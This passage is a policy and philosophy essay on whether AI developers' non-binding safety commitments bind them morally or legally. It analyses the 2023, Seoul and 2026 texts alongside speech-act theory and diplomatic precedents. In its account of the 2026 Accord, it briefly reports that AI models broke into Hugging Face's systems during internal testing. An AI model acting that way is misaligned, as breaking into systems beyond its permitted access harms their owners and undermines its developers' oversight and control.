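# Whether non-binding public safety commitments by AI developers create obligations

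## What AI developers have promised in public

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since 2023 they have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish what they find, guard the models against theft and, in the most far-reaching case, hold back a model that they cannot make safe. Governments brokered several of these promises and announced them from the White House or at international summits. Nearly all are called "voluntary" or "non-binding", and people disagree about whether a company has any obligation to keep them. The answer depends largely on exactly what the companies promised, and the wording varies considerably between texts.

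### Models, tests and frameworks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A promise about frontier models covers a changing set of products, because newer models become more capable. Companies train these models by running an expensive computation on an enormous amount of text and other data, which produces a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's permission, so promises about AI safety often include promises about computer security.

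Before release, developers run evaluations, tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Red-teaming is a common kind in which people try to make the model do something harmful. Developers then add safeguards: they filter the model's answers, watch for misuse, restrict access to the weights and train the model to refuse certain requests. They publish some or all of the test results in a model card, a report on the model's tests and limits that some companies call a system card.

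A safety framework is a developer's published policy that combines these practices. It states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Its central element is the threshold, the level of capability or risk at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Suppose a company sets a threshold at the point where a model could give a person with basic scientific training serious help in making a biological weapon. As long as evaluations place a model below that point, the company releases it with ordinary safeguards. If a new model crosses the threshold, the company must put better filters and tighter security in place before release, and if it has none that work, it must wait. The framework is a conditional promise, and its strength depends on who sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough.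 In practice the developer does all of this itself, sometimes with outside advice.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven US companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced eight undertakings together with the Biden administration. Eight more companies followed in a second round that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. The official text is the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. In it the companies undertake to:

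1. red-team their models, internally and with outside experts, for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
2. work toward sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
3. invest in cybersecurity and in protection against insiders, so that nobody steals unreleased weights;
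4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or similar tools that let users recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for;
7. prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. develop and deploy frontier systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

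These commitments differ greatly in how much they require. The eighth mostly commits a company to continuing its existing business. No one could say when a company had failed to "prioritize" research or to "work toward" sharing information. The sixth is much easier to check. It commits a company to publishing a report for every significant new public release within the scope of the commitments. The report should include the safety evaluations, the important limitations, the model's effects on societal risks and the results of adversarial testing. A model card contains roughly this information, so an outsider can check whether the card exists and what it covers.

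Even these commitments leave companies some latitude. Companies may omit findings on dangerous capabilities that they could not responsibly disclose, and the text sets no deadline for publishing reports. The commitments on red-teaming and reporting apply only to public releases, so they do not cover models that a company uses only internally. Under a scope clause, commitments that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than the company's "current most advanced model". "Current" could refer to the time of signing or the time of each release. If it refers to the time of signing, almost every later model of any size is covered. If it refers to the time of each release, the commitments cover only models more powerful than any the company has built before, and a smaller, cheaper model is exempt however many people use it.

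The document has no expiry date. The companies "intend" the commitments to stay in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. As written, the commitments do not depend on who is president. But declaring an intention is not quite the same as making a promise, and a company that later stopped following the commitments could reply that it had honestly reported its plans and then changed them.

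### Company frameworks and the Seoul commitments

The White House text contains no thresholds, and no company that signed it promised to withhold a model. Individual developers were the first to make such promises. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later that year. Each company wrote its own policy, and no government was a party to either.

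The next joint text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, turned this practice into a general expectation. The British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 that 16 organisations had agreed to it. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine American organisations (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI). The other seven were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. The update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. Longterm Wiki puts the total at 20, including Nvidia.

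AGORA's archive of AI policy documents has the full wording under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each organisation promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. There it would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks become intolerable unless the company adequately reduces them. It would explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of situations beyond them, define them so that someone could assess whether a model had crossed one, and describe in advance what it would do if that happened. In the strongest sentence in any of the joint texts, the organisations commit "in the extreme" "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risks below the thresholds.

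The promise covers decisions to "develop" a model as well as to "deploy" it, so it applies even to models that the company never intends to sell. But the companies proceed "only if they assess" that the remaining risk is low enough, which leaves the judgement with them. They should take advice on thresholds from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", but nobody outside the company has a veto. They may also change their approaches as the science develops, provided that they announce the changes and give reasons. Companies have since made changes, in some cases weakening what they had promised.

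The Seoul signatories also affirmed, as current best practice, a list that matches the eight White House commitments almost item for item. Companies that had never joined the White House commitments, such as Samsung, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, so took on most of their content. The Seoul list is less detailed, however. Its commitment on reporting is a single phrase about capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and does not list what a report should contain.

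Several companies timed their frameworks to the French summit. Wildeford wrote from Paris, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 had just published frameworks and that Google DeepMind had updated its own. He saw this as a sign that the industry took its commitments seriously, but warned that companies could withdraw at any time and might face few consequences.

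### The 2026 Accord

The most recent joint promise followed a series of accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing, and other developers then reported incidents of their own. On 29 September President Trump met more than a dozen technology executives at the White House. He and six of them signed a one-page text, "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump then posted on Truth Social. The six were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended but did not sign (Hindustan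 Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*), though both companies had joined the 2023 and Seoul texts.

The Accord's title can mislead because many writers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that the term refers broadly to AI in the Accord. On the same day, Trump signed an order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

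The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company is to have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
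- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and sees that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. They wrote that it might make sense over time to turn these steps into law, but that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it.

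The Accord concerns how a company supervises itself. It sets no thresholds and contains no promise to hold back a model, so on that point it is weaker than the Seoul text. But all six companies had already joined the Seoul commitments, and nothing in the Accord withdraws the promise they made there.

The National Law Review identifies other gaps in the Accord. It creates no legal requirement or penalties, and it puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It names no auditors and sets no standards for their qualifications, independence or methods. Companies don't have to publish the audits, so the public may have to rely on the companies' own accounts of the results. The Accord also has no rule about what a board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem.

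The signed text also had no deadlines. The companies supplied some on 3 December 2026, when they met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the dates from the White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
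| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum company standards for the controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors to check compliance with the Accord |

The deadlines make it possible to identify a company that does nothing, but they do less to show whether the controls are any good. A company meets the second deadline by hiring an auditor, and, as Stan points out, the auditor has no deadline for finishing the work. The companies agreed only that they "will aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

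### What "non-binding" leaves open

On the day of the signing, a reporter asked Trump whether the agreement was binding in any way. "I think it's morally binding," he answered, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). CBS News used the phrase in its headline, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Trump also called the agreement "almost like a constitution". In reply to other questions, he said that the companies understood they had to "self-police" and that the Justice Department and the FBI provided regulation in any case, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

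A commitment is non-binding when its text or setting gives nobody an agreed legal right to enforce it. The 2023 and Seoul texts both use the word "voluntary", and neither they nor the Accord give a regulator, a customer or another signatory a remedy against a company that falls short. A company's own framework has no other party. But the label "non-binding" describes only what the participants agreed about enforcement. Courts and regulators have their own rules about what companies tell the public, and a person can betray someone's trust without having a contract with them. So whether these promises create obligations is several questions, and an answer to one does not answer the others.

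If a company promises a safety report with each major model and then releases a model without one, questions arise about both moral and legal duty. The moral question is whether the company has done wrong, and to whom: the government that stood beside it at the announcement, the users who relied on the promise, or the public. The legal question is whether anyone can bring the company before a court or a regulator, and under which law, since a voluntary text might still matter to a claim about misleading consumers or investors.

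Whether the promise changes behaviour is an empirical question, separate from whether it creates a duty of either kind. A company may fail to write a report it owes, or publish one it doesn't owe because, as Wildeford argues, people are watching and backsliding can bring public anger and government action. A company that publishes every report on time might also have done so without promising anything, since customers want to know what they are buying. Finding the promise's effect therefore requires comparing what the company did with what it would have done without the promise.

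## How statements, assurances and commitments differ

A company can talk about its future conduct in several ways, only some of which create obligations. The invented examples below illustrate the five that matter here, and all concern outside audits so that the differences are easier to see.

- A prediction forecasts an event: "By 2028 outside auditors will check every frontier model." If they don't, the speaker was mistaken but has not broken a promise.
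- A statement of belief or value expresses what the speaker thinks true or good: "Frontier models need outside audits." A company that believes this and never hires an auditor may be hypocritical, but it has not gone back on its word.
- A statement of present intention reports a plan: "We plan to hire an outside auditor next year." It is true if the plan exists when the speaker reports it, even if the company later drops the plan.
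- An assurance invites someone to rely on the speaker's future conduct: "You can count on us to have our models audited." Speakers often give assurances informally and without agreed terms.
- A commitment undertakes the act: "We will have an outside auditor test each new model before we release it." The speaker gives up the freedom to drop the act merely because something else now looks more attractive.

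Assurances and commitments overlap. Companies make many commitments to reassure people, and a clear enough assurance can amount to a commitment. But an assurance can also lead someone to rely on the speaker while leaving unclear what the speaker has committed to do. Several of the disputes below concern assurances of this kind.

### What a speaker does in saying "we will"

The philosopher J. L. Austin laid the groundwork for these distinctions in his 1955 Harvard lectures, published as *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). He observed that people use some sentences to perform an act rather than to describe something, and he called such utterances performative. For example, a person who says "I promise to come" makes the promise by saying those words. "I shall come" is harder to classify because it could be a promise, a plan or a forecast.

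"We will" has the same ambiguity in corporate texts. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories of the 2026 Accord declared that their four layers of controls will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. This is a forecast of how other people will feel, which nobody can promise.

John Searle, a student of Austin's, set out in *Speech Acts* (1969) what has to hold for an utterance to be a promise. In simplified form, there are four conditions:

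1. The speaker talks about a future act of their own.
2. The listener would prefer that the speaker do it, and it is not obvious to both that the speaker would do it anyway.
3. The speaker intends to do it.
4. The speaker means the utterance to place them under an obligation to do it.

The third condition concerns sincerity, but a promise can exist without it. Austin classed the insincere promise as an abuse of the procedure, in which the speaker still makes a promise but does so dishonestly. Searle adjusted his account to cover such cases, requiring only that the speaker take responsibility for intending to do what was promised. A company therefore cannot escape a promise by revealing that it never meant to keep it.

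Under Searle's second condition, some items that companies have labelled commitments may not be promises. One example is the eighth White House commitment of 2023, which mostly covers the companies' existing business.

Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) also distinguishes forecasts from promises. A forecast is supposed to match events, so the forecaster should correct it when events go differently, whereas someone who makes a promise should change their conduct to match their words. Statements of intention don't fit neatly into either category. Austin listed "intend" among the verbs that commit a speaker, though he noted that declaring an intention differs from giving an undertaking. Searle removed "intend" from the list. His view suits corporate texts better because companies are fairly careful about choosing "intend" over "commit".

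### Six tests

Developers rarely label their sentences as statements, assurances or commitments, and those labels can be wrong. Six features help to classify a sentence: the verb, the addressee, how specifically it describes the act, any conditions or ways out, the speaker's authority, and whether the organisation wrote the words down and adopted them.

The verb is the first clue to whether a sentence states a belief or makes a commitment. The White House text of 2023 mixes both kinds of verb within single paragraphs. In the passage on watermarking, the companies "recognize" that people should be able to tell when content is AI-generated, which is a belief, and then "agree to develop robust mechanisms" for this purpose, which is an undertaking. Context can change what a verb does. The companies "commit to publish" reports on new models, and the next sentence lists what these reports "should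 include". Because it follows "commit", this "should" specifies what the companies have promised to publish. Without the earlier "commit", it would only express an opinion about good reports.

A belief can be stated without addressing anyone, but a promise is normally made to someone, who can then complain if it is broken or release the speaker from it. The 2023 text names no addressee for the list as a whole, although the companies announced it alongside the government and wrote that users should understand the limits of the systems they use. Its audience is therefore easy to identify, but it is less clear who could release a company from a commitment.

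Even firmly worded commitments vary widely in how specific they are. The companies "will treat" unreleased weights as core intellectual property, which includes giving access only to people whose jobs require it. An inspector could check that against a list of accounts. The companies also "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, which is compatible with almost any staffing decision.

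A promise to hold back a model if its safeguards fail is still a promise, so a condition does not by itself reduce a commitment to something weaker. A right to withdraw at will does weaken it, because the speaker then keeps much of the freedom that a commitment gives up. The phrase "we will aim to" falls between the two because it commits the speaker to an effort but not to a result.

Authority and adoption concern who is speaking. Austin held that a performative misfires when the wrong person attempts it, such as someone who tries to name a ship without the power to do so. An engineer who tells a conference that her employer will never release a certain kind of model has probably expressed a hope. A chief executive can usually speak for the company, but may still be speaking loosely. After the White House meeting in September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said of advancing AI that "we're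 going to do it responsibly and safely" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Huang has the authority to speak for Nvidia, and he was inviting the public to trust the industry. But he was speaking to reporters, "we" covered several companies, and he named no particular act, so his remark is an assurance rather than a commitment. A written text that the organisation has approved removes doubts about the wording and about whether it represents the organisation.

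### The 2026 Accord, sentence by sentence

People who described the Accord in its first days disagreed about what kind of text it was. In one answer, House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of principles, a statement of standards, a set of voluntary commitments and a list of expectations (quoted in Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). webindia123 reported that the document "mandates" the four layers. Business Standard wrote that the Accord "asks" companies to strengthen their safety checks, and later that they "have committed" to working with outside auditors. The Accord's wording gives some support to most of these descriptions, because its sentences serve different purposes.

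The sentence that introduces the four layers begins "we believe each company should implement". Taken alone, it is a statement of value, because "believe" marks an opinion and "should" marks what would be right for companies to do. A signatory could sincerely hold this opinion, never hire an auditor and still have said nothing false.

In a later line, the companies say they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". This is a commitment, because it concerns their own conduct and an outsider could check whether they did it. It is easy to keep, because "regularly" could mean every month or every year, and a meeting can end without a standard.

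The best-informed criticism of the text centres on these two sentences. It comes from Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks and negotiates agreements with companies to reduce them. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Martin applied the same standard to the Accord in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published two days after the signing. He found the language "conspicuously noncommittal". He wrote that a government lawyer would immediately replace "believe" and "should" in a CFIUS agreement with "will" or "shall", because "believe" and "should" are unfalsifiable. He found "will" only in the line about meetings. He also noted that this line serves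 the companies' interests, since Amodei had asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions so that AI developers could cooperate on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were reportedly in talks already, so the promise to meet barely satisfies Searle's condition that the promised act not be obvious in advance.

Martin is right about the sentence with "believe" and "should", which contains no statement by the companies about their own conduct. But in the closing line, the signatories call implementing "these controls and audits" critical to a safe future and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". "This" refers to implementing the controls and audits, so here the companies do make a statement about their own conduct, and it covers the four layers.

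The rest of the sentence favours reading "are committed" as an undertaking, because it concerns specific acts such as hiring an auditor. On its own, the phrase could describe an attitude, as when a hotel is "committed to excellence". Austin noticed a similar ambiguity in "I am sorry", which may report a feeling or perform an apology, whereas "I apologise" can only do the latter. "We commit" would have been clearer. The line begins "Regardless of whether this is required of companies", so a signatory cannot plead that no law demanded the controls. The document is headed "Joint Commitment", and leaders of the companies signed it. One of them, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the next day that the leaders of every major American lab "have committed to implementing" internal controls and multiple layers of audits, and that this should give people more confidence, in a post reproduced by The Western Journal.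 The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* also notes that the agreement describes the measures as the companies' commitments. The deadlines that the companies accepted in December are further evidence that they regarded the four layers as an undertaking.

So the Accord makes firmer commitments than Martin's reading of its verbs suggests, but his complaint about verification still holds. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky points out that the text leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined and offers no way to measure them. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objects that companies may define safety on their own terms.

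The fourth layer, the board committee, also has difficulty meeting the test of authority. Boards normally appoint their own committees, and an independent committee is supposed to be able to overrule the executives. A chief executive who signs the Accord can promise to propose a committee and cooperate with it, but only the board can promise to create one. The signatories are executives, some of whom are also directors. This may be one reason the December wording on the committee's meeting became "will aim".

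### "Not one inch": the spoken assurances of 1990

Diplomats have argued about the same distinctions for decades. In early 1990 the United States wanted a reunited Germany to belong to NATO, the Western military alliance, and needed Soviet consent. On 9 February Secretary of State James Baker asked the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, whether he would prefer a Germany independent of NATO with no American troops, or one tied to NATO with assurances that the alliance's jurisdiction would not move "one inch" eastward. Gorbachev replied that any extension of NATO's zone would be unacceptable, and Baker agreed. The West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, spoke to Gorbachev in similar terms the next day.

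The US government soon dropped Baker's formula, because a united Germany could hardly be in NATO if the alliance's jurisdiction stopped halfway across it. The treaty that the two German states and the four wartime Allies signed that September barred foreign troops and nuclear weapons from the former East Germany but contained nothing about countries further east. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and Russian leaders have accused the West of breaking its word ever since.

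Historians disagree about what Baker's words amounted to. Mark Kramer argued in *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia* (2009) that the conversations concerned only East Germany and that nobody gave a pledge about the rest of Eastern Europe. Joshua Itzkowitz Shifrinson replied in *Deal or No Deal?* (2016) that states often rely on informal understandings, and that American officials had led Moscow to expect that NATO would not expand. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, then published declassified records in *NATO Expansion: What Gorbachev Heard* (2017) and found in them a "cascade of assurances" from several Western leaders. Mary Elise Sarotte concluded in *Not One Inch* (2021) that Baker did float the idea of NATO not expanding, but that Gorbachev failed to secure it in writing before he accepted other terms. Gorbachev himself said in 2014 that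 the parties had not discussed NATO expansion at all in those years, but also that the later enlargement had violated the spirit of the assurances he received.

This dispute is partly about facts, chiefly whether the speakers had only East Germany in mind, and partly about classification, where the six tests help. Baker was a senior official speaking to a definite addressee. But he put the idea as a question about a possible bargain, the president and the other NATO members had not adopted it, and the text everyone signed left it out. Those features point to an assurance offered during negotiations and count against a commitment by the alliance. They don't show that Gorbachev was foolish to rely on it or that the West was blameless. They also don't settle whether inviting reliance creates a separate moral duty.

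### "Assurances" or "guarantees": Budapest, 1994

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, although Moscow kept control over their use. Ukraine agreed to give them up in return for, among other things, written assurances in the Budapest Memorandum, which it signed with Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States on 5 December 1994.

The full title refers to "security assurances", and the Americans had insisted on the word "assurances". Steven Pifer, a US diplomat who took part in the negotiations, explains in *The Trilateral Process* (2011) that American officials used "guarantee" for the kind of military obligation the United States owed its NATO allies, which they were not prepared to offer Ukraine. The Ukrainian and Russian versions use the ordinary word for "guarantees", so the American side put on record that the word meant the same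 in those versions as the English "assurance".

The Memorandum's wording is stronger than its title suggests. The three other states "reaffirm their commitment" to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and reaffirm an obligation not to threaten or use force against it. They also undertake to seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine becomes the victim of aggression involving nuclear weapons. All four states "will consult" if questions arise about "these commitments". Their leaders signed the text on behalf of the states. So in the terms used here, much of the Memorandum consists of commitments, whatever their legal effect.

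The word "assurances" limited what Britain and the United States had to do if another country attacked Ukraine. It did not weaken Russia's own undertaking to respect Ukraine's borders, which Russia broke when it seized Crimea in 2014. Britain and the United States held consultations with Ukraine in Paris that March, which Russia did not join, but the text did not require them to defend Ukraine militarily. Many Ukrainians had understood the document to offer more protection than that, partly because of the word used in the Ukrainian version.

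Lawyers drafting AI commitments face the same choice of nouns. The headings of the Accord and the Budapest Memorandum are both poor guides to what the signatories took on. The Accord's heading uses the word "commitment", but its central sentence states only a belief. The Budapest text contains several firm undertakings, although its title refers only to "assurances".

### What Anthropic reportedly told early backers

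The hardest case to assess among AI developers is one with no agreed public wording. Several people have since reported that Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, told early supporters it would not push forward the frontier of AI capability, meaning it would not be the one to release a model clearly better than everyone else's.

The reports attracted wide attention in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that its largest version outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic's first funding round, wrote online that Dario Amodei had told him the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen then described a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, from which Gwern got the impression that Anthropic would build models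 at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best ones to the public and wait for a competitor to move first. This account supports Moskovitz's, though Gwern was not reporting as an investor.

Anthropic's public language was softer. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company said it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but had put safety research ahead of public release, and had begun deploying the model once the gap to the public state of the art had narrowed. These statements express a preference and describe past decisions, but do not promise anything about later models.

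In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic planned a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day. The company also predicted that whoever had the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. An investor who read the document in 2023 had little reason to expect Anthropic to stay behind its competitors. The document doesn't disprove the earlier conversations, though, since Anthropic could have changed its strategy, and both accounts allow for building powerful models without releasing them.

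Two people who spoke with Amodei independently understood him to mean that Anthropic would hold back on releases, and the company's behaviour in 2022 was consistent with that. However, both accounts are recollections, and neither man published a written undertaking from the company. The accounts also differ in wording, since "meaningfully" leaves room for small advances and a policy of releasing only second-best models does not. Amodei had the authority to speak for Anthropic, and investors rely on what founders tell them when deciding where to put their money. If Moskovitz's account is accurate, he received at least an assurance. Calling it a commitment by the company would require better evidence of what was said and that the company adopted it, such as an email or investor document from 2021 or 2022 that states the policy and any exceptions.

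## Whether a public promise binds morally

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an assurance can create a moral duty even when it falls short of a promise. He traces the duty to what a speaker has deliberately led someone else to expect, so the exact wording matters less, and the duty can exist without a contract or a penalty. The theory therefore suits AI developers' public statements, many of which are hard to classify.

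In a hypothetical case, a developer trains its models in a city whose council is about to pass a law on dangerous AI. The developer announces that it will pause work on any model that could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, and will resume only when it has safeguards that work. The council drops the law, citing the announcement. Two years later, one of the developer's models could give a novice that help. By then a rival has overtaken the developer, and the developer's executives want to keep working on the model.

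### Scanlon's argument

Scanlon's principle of fidelity, or Principle F, appears in full in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008). Applied to the city, and with three conditions about mutual knowledge merged into one, the argument runs:

1. The developer voluntarily and intentionally led the city to expect a pause, unless the city agreed otherwise.
2. The developer knew that the city wanted to be assured of this.
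3. It spoke in order to give that assurance, and had good reason to believe that it had succeeded.
4. Each side knew all this, and knew that the other knew it.
5. No special justification excuses the developer from pausing.
6. The city has not released it.

So the developer must pause.

The principle rests on Scanlon's wider moral theory, on which an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Whether someone could reasonably reject a rule depends on how the burdens of having it compare with the burdens of doing without it. Thomsen (2011) sets out this comparison in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*. Speakers can easily escape the duty by adding that they may change their minds. Listeners have a good deal at stake because they want the thing itself to happen, not just to feel confident that it will. The council wants there to be no unprotected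 model that helps people make weapons more than it wants peace of mind.

The council would have passed the law if the announcement had included the words "but we may change our minds", so the developer might object that it had no easy way to avoid an obligation. This hardly helps the developer, because it got what it wanted from the council by leaving those words out.

Principle F does not depend on any established custom of promising. Scanlon imagines two strangers from different societies on opposite banks of a river, each with the other's hunting weapon. As Liberman (2020) describes the case, they can successfully promise to return each other's weapons although they share no convention of promising. This independence from custom makes the principle useful for AI commitments, which are recent and have few settled customs about what they mean.

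David Hume and John Rawls, by contrast, thought promising was a social practice. For Rawls, someone who breaks a promise takes unfair advantage of a practice that others keep going. But then everyone who supports the practice would have the same complaint. In *Scanlon’s Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, van Roojen points out that people think the promise-breaker owes the apology to the recipient of the promise, and that only the recipient can forgive. The council gave up a law because of the announcement, so it has a grievance that a newspaper reader in another country does not.

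### Duties to take care, warn and prevent losses

Scanlon also defends several weaker duties, which a speaker can breach without breaking a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* quotes two of them. Principle M forbids manipulating someone into acting by leading them to expect a return that one never intends to give. Principle D requires due care not to create reasonable but false expectations when people are likely to suffer significant loss by relying on them. Under Principle L, someone who has created such an expectation must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explains that a speaker can satisfy these weaker principles by warning or compensating the other person.

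If the developer never meant to pause and made the announcement only to stop the law, it wrongly manipulated the council when it spoke, whether or not a model ever crossed the threshold. If it was sincere but never checked whether its contracts with investors and customers would allow a pause, it was careless. If it was sincere and careful but later changed its strategy, it had to tell the council while there was still time to pass the law, or make up for the loss in some other way, such as backing a new bill.

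None of these duties requires the developer to pause, but Scanlon's Principle F does. Scanlon denies that a warning can always replace performance, even if it comes before the listener has made any further decision. Principle F can also apply when the listener suffers no loss. In Scanlon's example, a man asks you to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. You owe him your silence even though he would have done nothing differently without your promise. By the same reasoning, the developer would owe the city a pause even if the council had never considered a law.

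The weaker duties matter most for statements that may not be commitments, such as what Anthropic reportedly told its early backers about staying behind the frontier. If the company gave that assurance and then changed its plans, it arguably owed a prompt warning to anyone who had relied on the assurance when investing, even if the assurance was not a promise.

### Giving reasons and giving one's word

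Principle F may be too broad. In *Limited Assurance*, Lewinsohn (2021) imagines a high school senior, Jacob, whose father fears that he will enlist in a war. Jacob calms him by listing his reasons for staying out: he objects to the war, he has shin splints, and he plans to go to university with his girlfriend. Then the relationship ends, the enemy kills a friend, and Jacob finds boots that protect his legs. He prepares to enlist. Jacob meant to reassure his father and succeeded, so he seems to meet Scanlon's conditions. But he never gave his word, and Lewinsohn argues that he does not owe it to his father to stay at home.

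A defender of Scanlon could reply that Jacob assured his father only that he would not enlist as long as his reasons held. Lewinsohn rejects this because Jacob wanted his father to stop worrying altogether. Lewinsohn's objection seems right about Jacob, and it gives a practical test for corporate statements. Suppose the developer had told the council that it had no wish to build dangerous models, that its investors were patient and that its rivals were years behind. Those are reasons to predict a pause, but the prediction fails once the rivals catch up. If the developer says "We will pause", it invites the council to count on it even if its reasons change. Anthropic's 2023 explanation of why it had delayed releasing Claude is closer to Jacob's speech than to a promise.

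### An audience that does not believe the promise

Under Scanlon's Principle F, a promise creates an obligation only if the listener expects it to be kept. Scanlon accepts that the principle creates no obligation to repay in his Profligate Pal case, in which a friend has broken so many promises to repay money that nobody believes the next one. Applied to AI developers, this result is perverse, because a company could reduce its future duties by repeatedly breaking its promises. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends a version of Scanlon's theory but objects that the original wrongly leaves some people unable to make binding promises.

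Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace raised a related worry that the principle is circular. The council expects a pause because it thinks the developer would be obliged to pause, but under Principle F the developer has that obligation only if the council already expects it. Scanlon answers that the duty not to mislead applies before this expectation exists. If the council believes that the developer takes this duty seriously, it can infer that the developer intends to pause, and so has a basis for expecting a pause. This answer works on the day of the announcement but less well two years later, because an honest developer that changes its mind has misled nobody about its original intentions.

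Van Roojen replies that nothing in the principle requires the expectation to come before the obligation, so both can arise together. Corporate promises also have some protection from the circularity objection that private ones may lack. Passi (2023) notes in *Promising by Normative Assurance* that the circularity does not arise when a speaker can point to independent reasons for expecting the act. A developer that has published its tests, reserved money for a pause and given a named official the power to order one has supplied such reasons, so its promise is less exposed to the objection than an executive's bare pledge.

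Passi's own remedy requires the promiser to convince the recipient only that failing to act would wrong them, and the recipient must accept this. A councillor could therefore think the developer quite likely to break its word and still have a claim if it did. Kolodny and Wallace combine Scanlon's principle with Rawls's, so that a disbelieved promiser still has a duty to respect the practice of promising, but that duty isn't owed to the council in particular. Passi's solution fits the case better because councillors can accept a promise cautiously and still complain when the developer breaks it.

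### Authority and joint commitment

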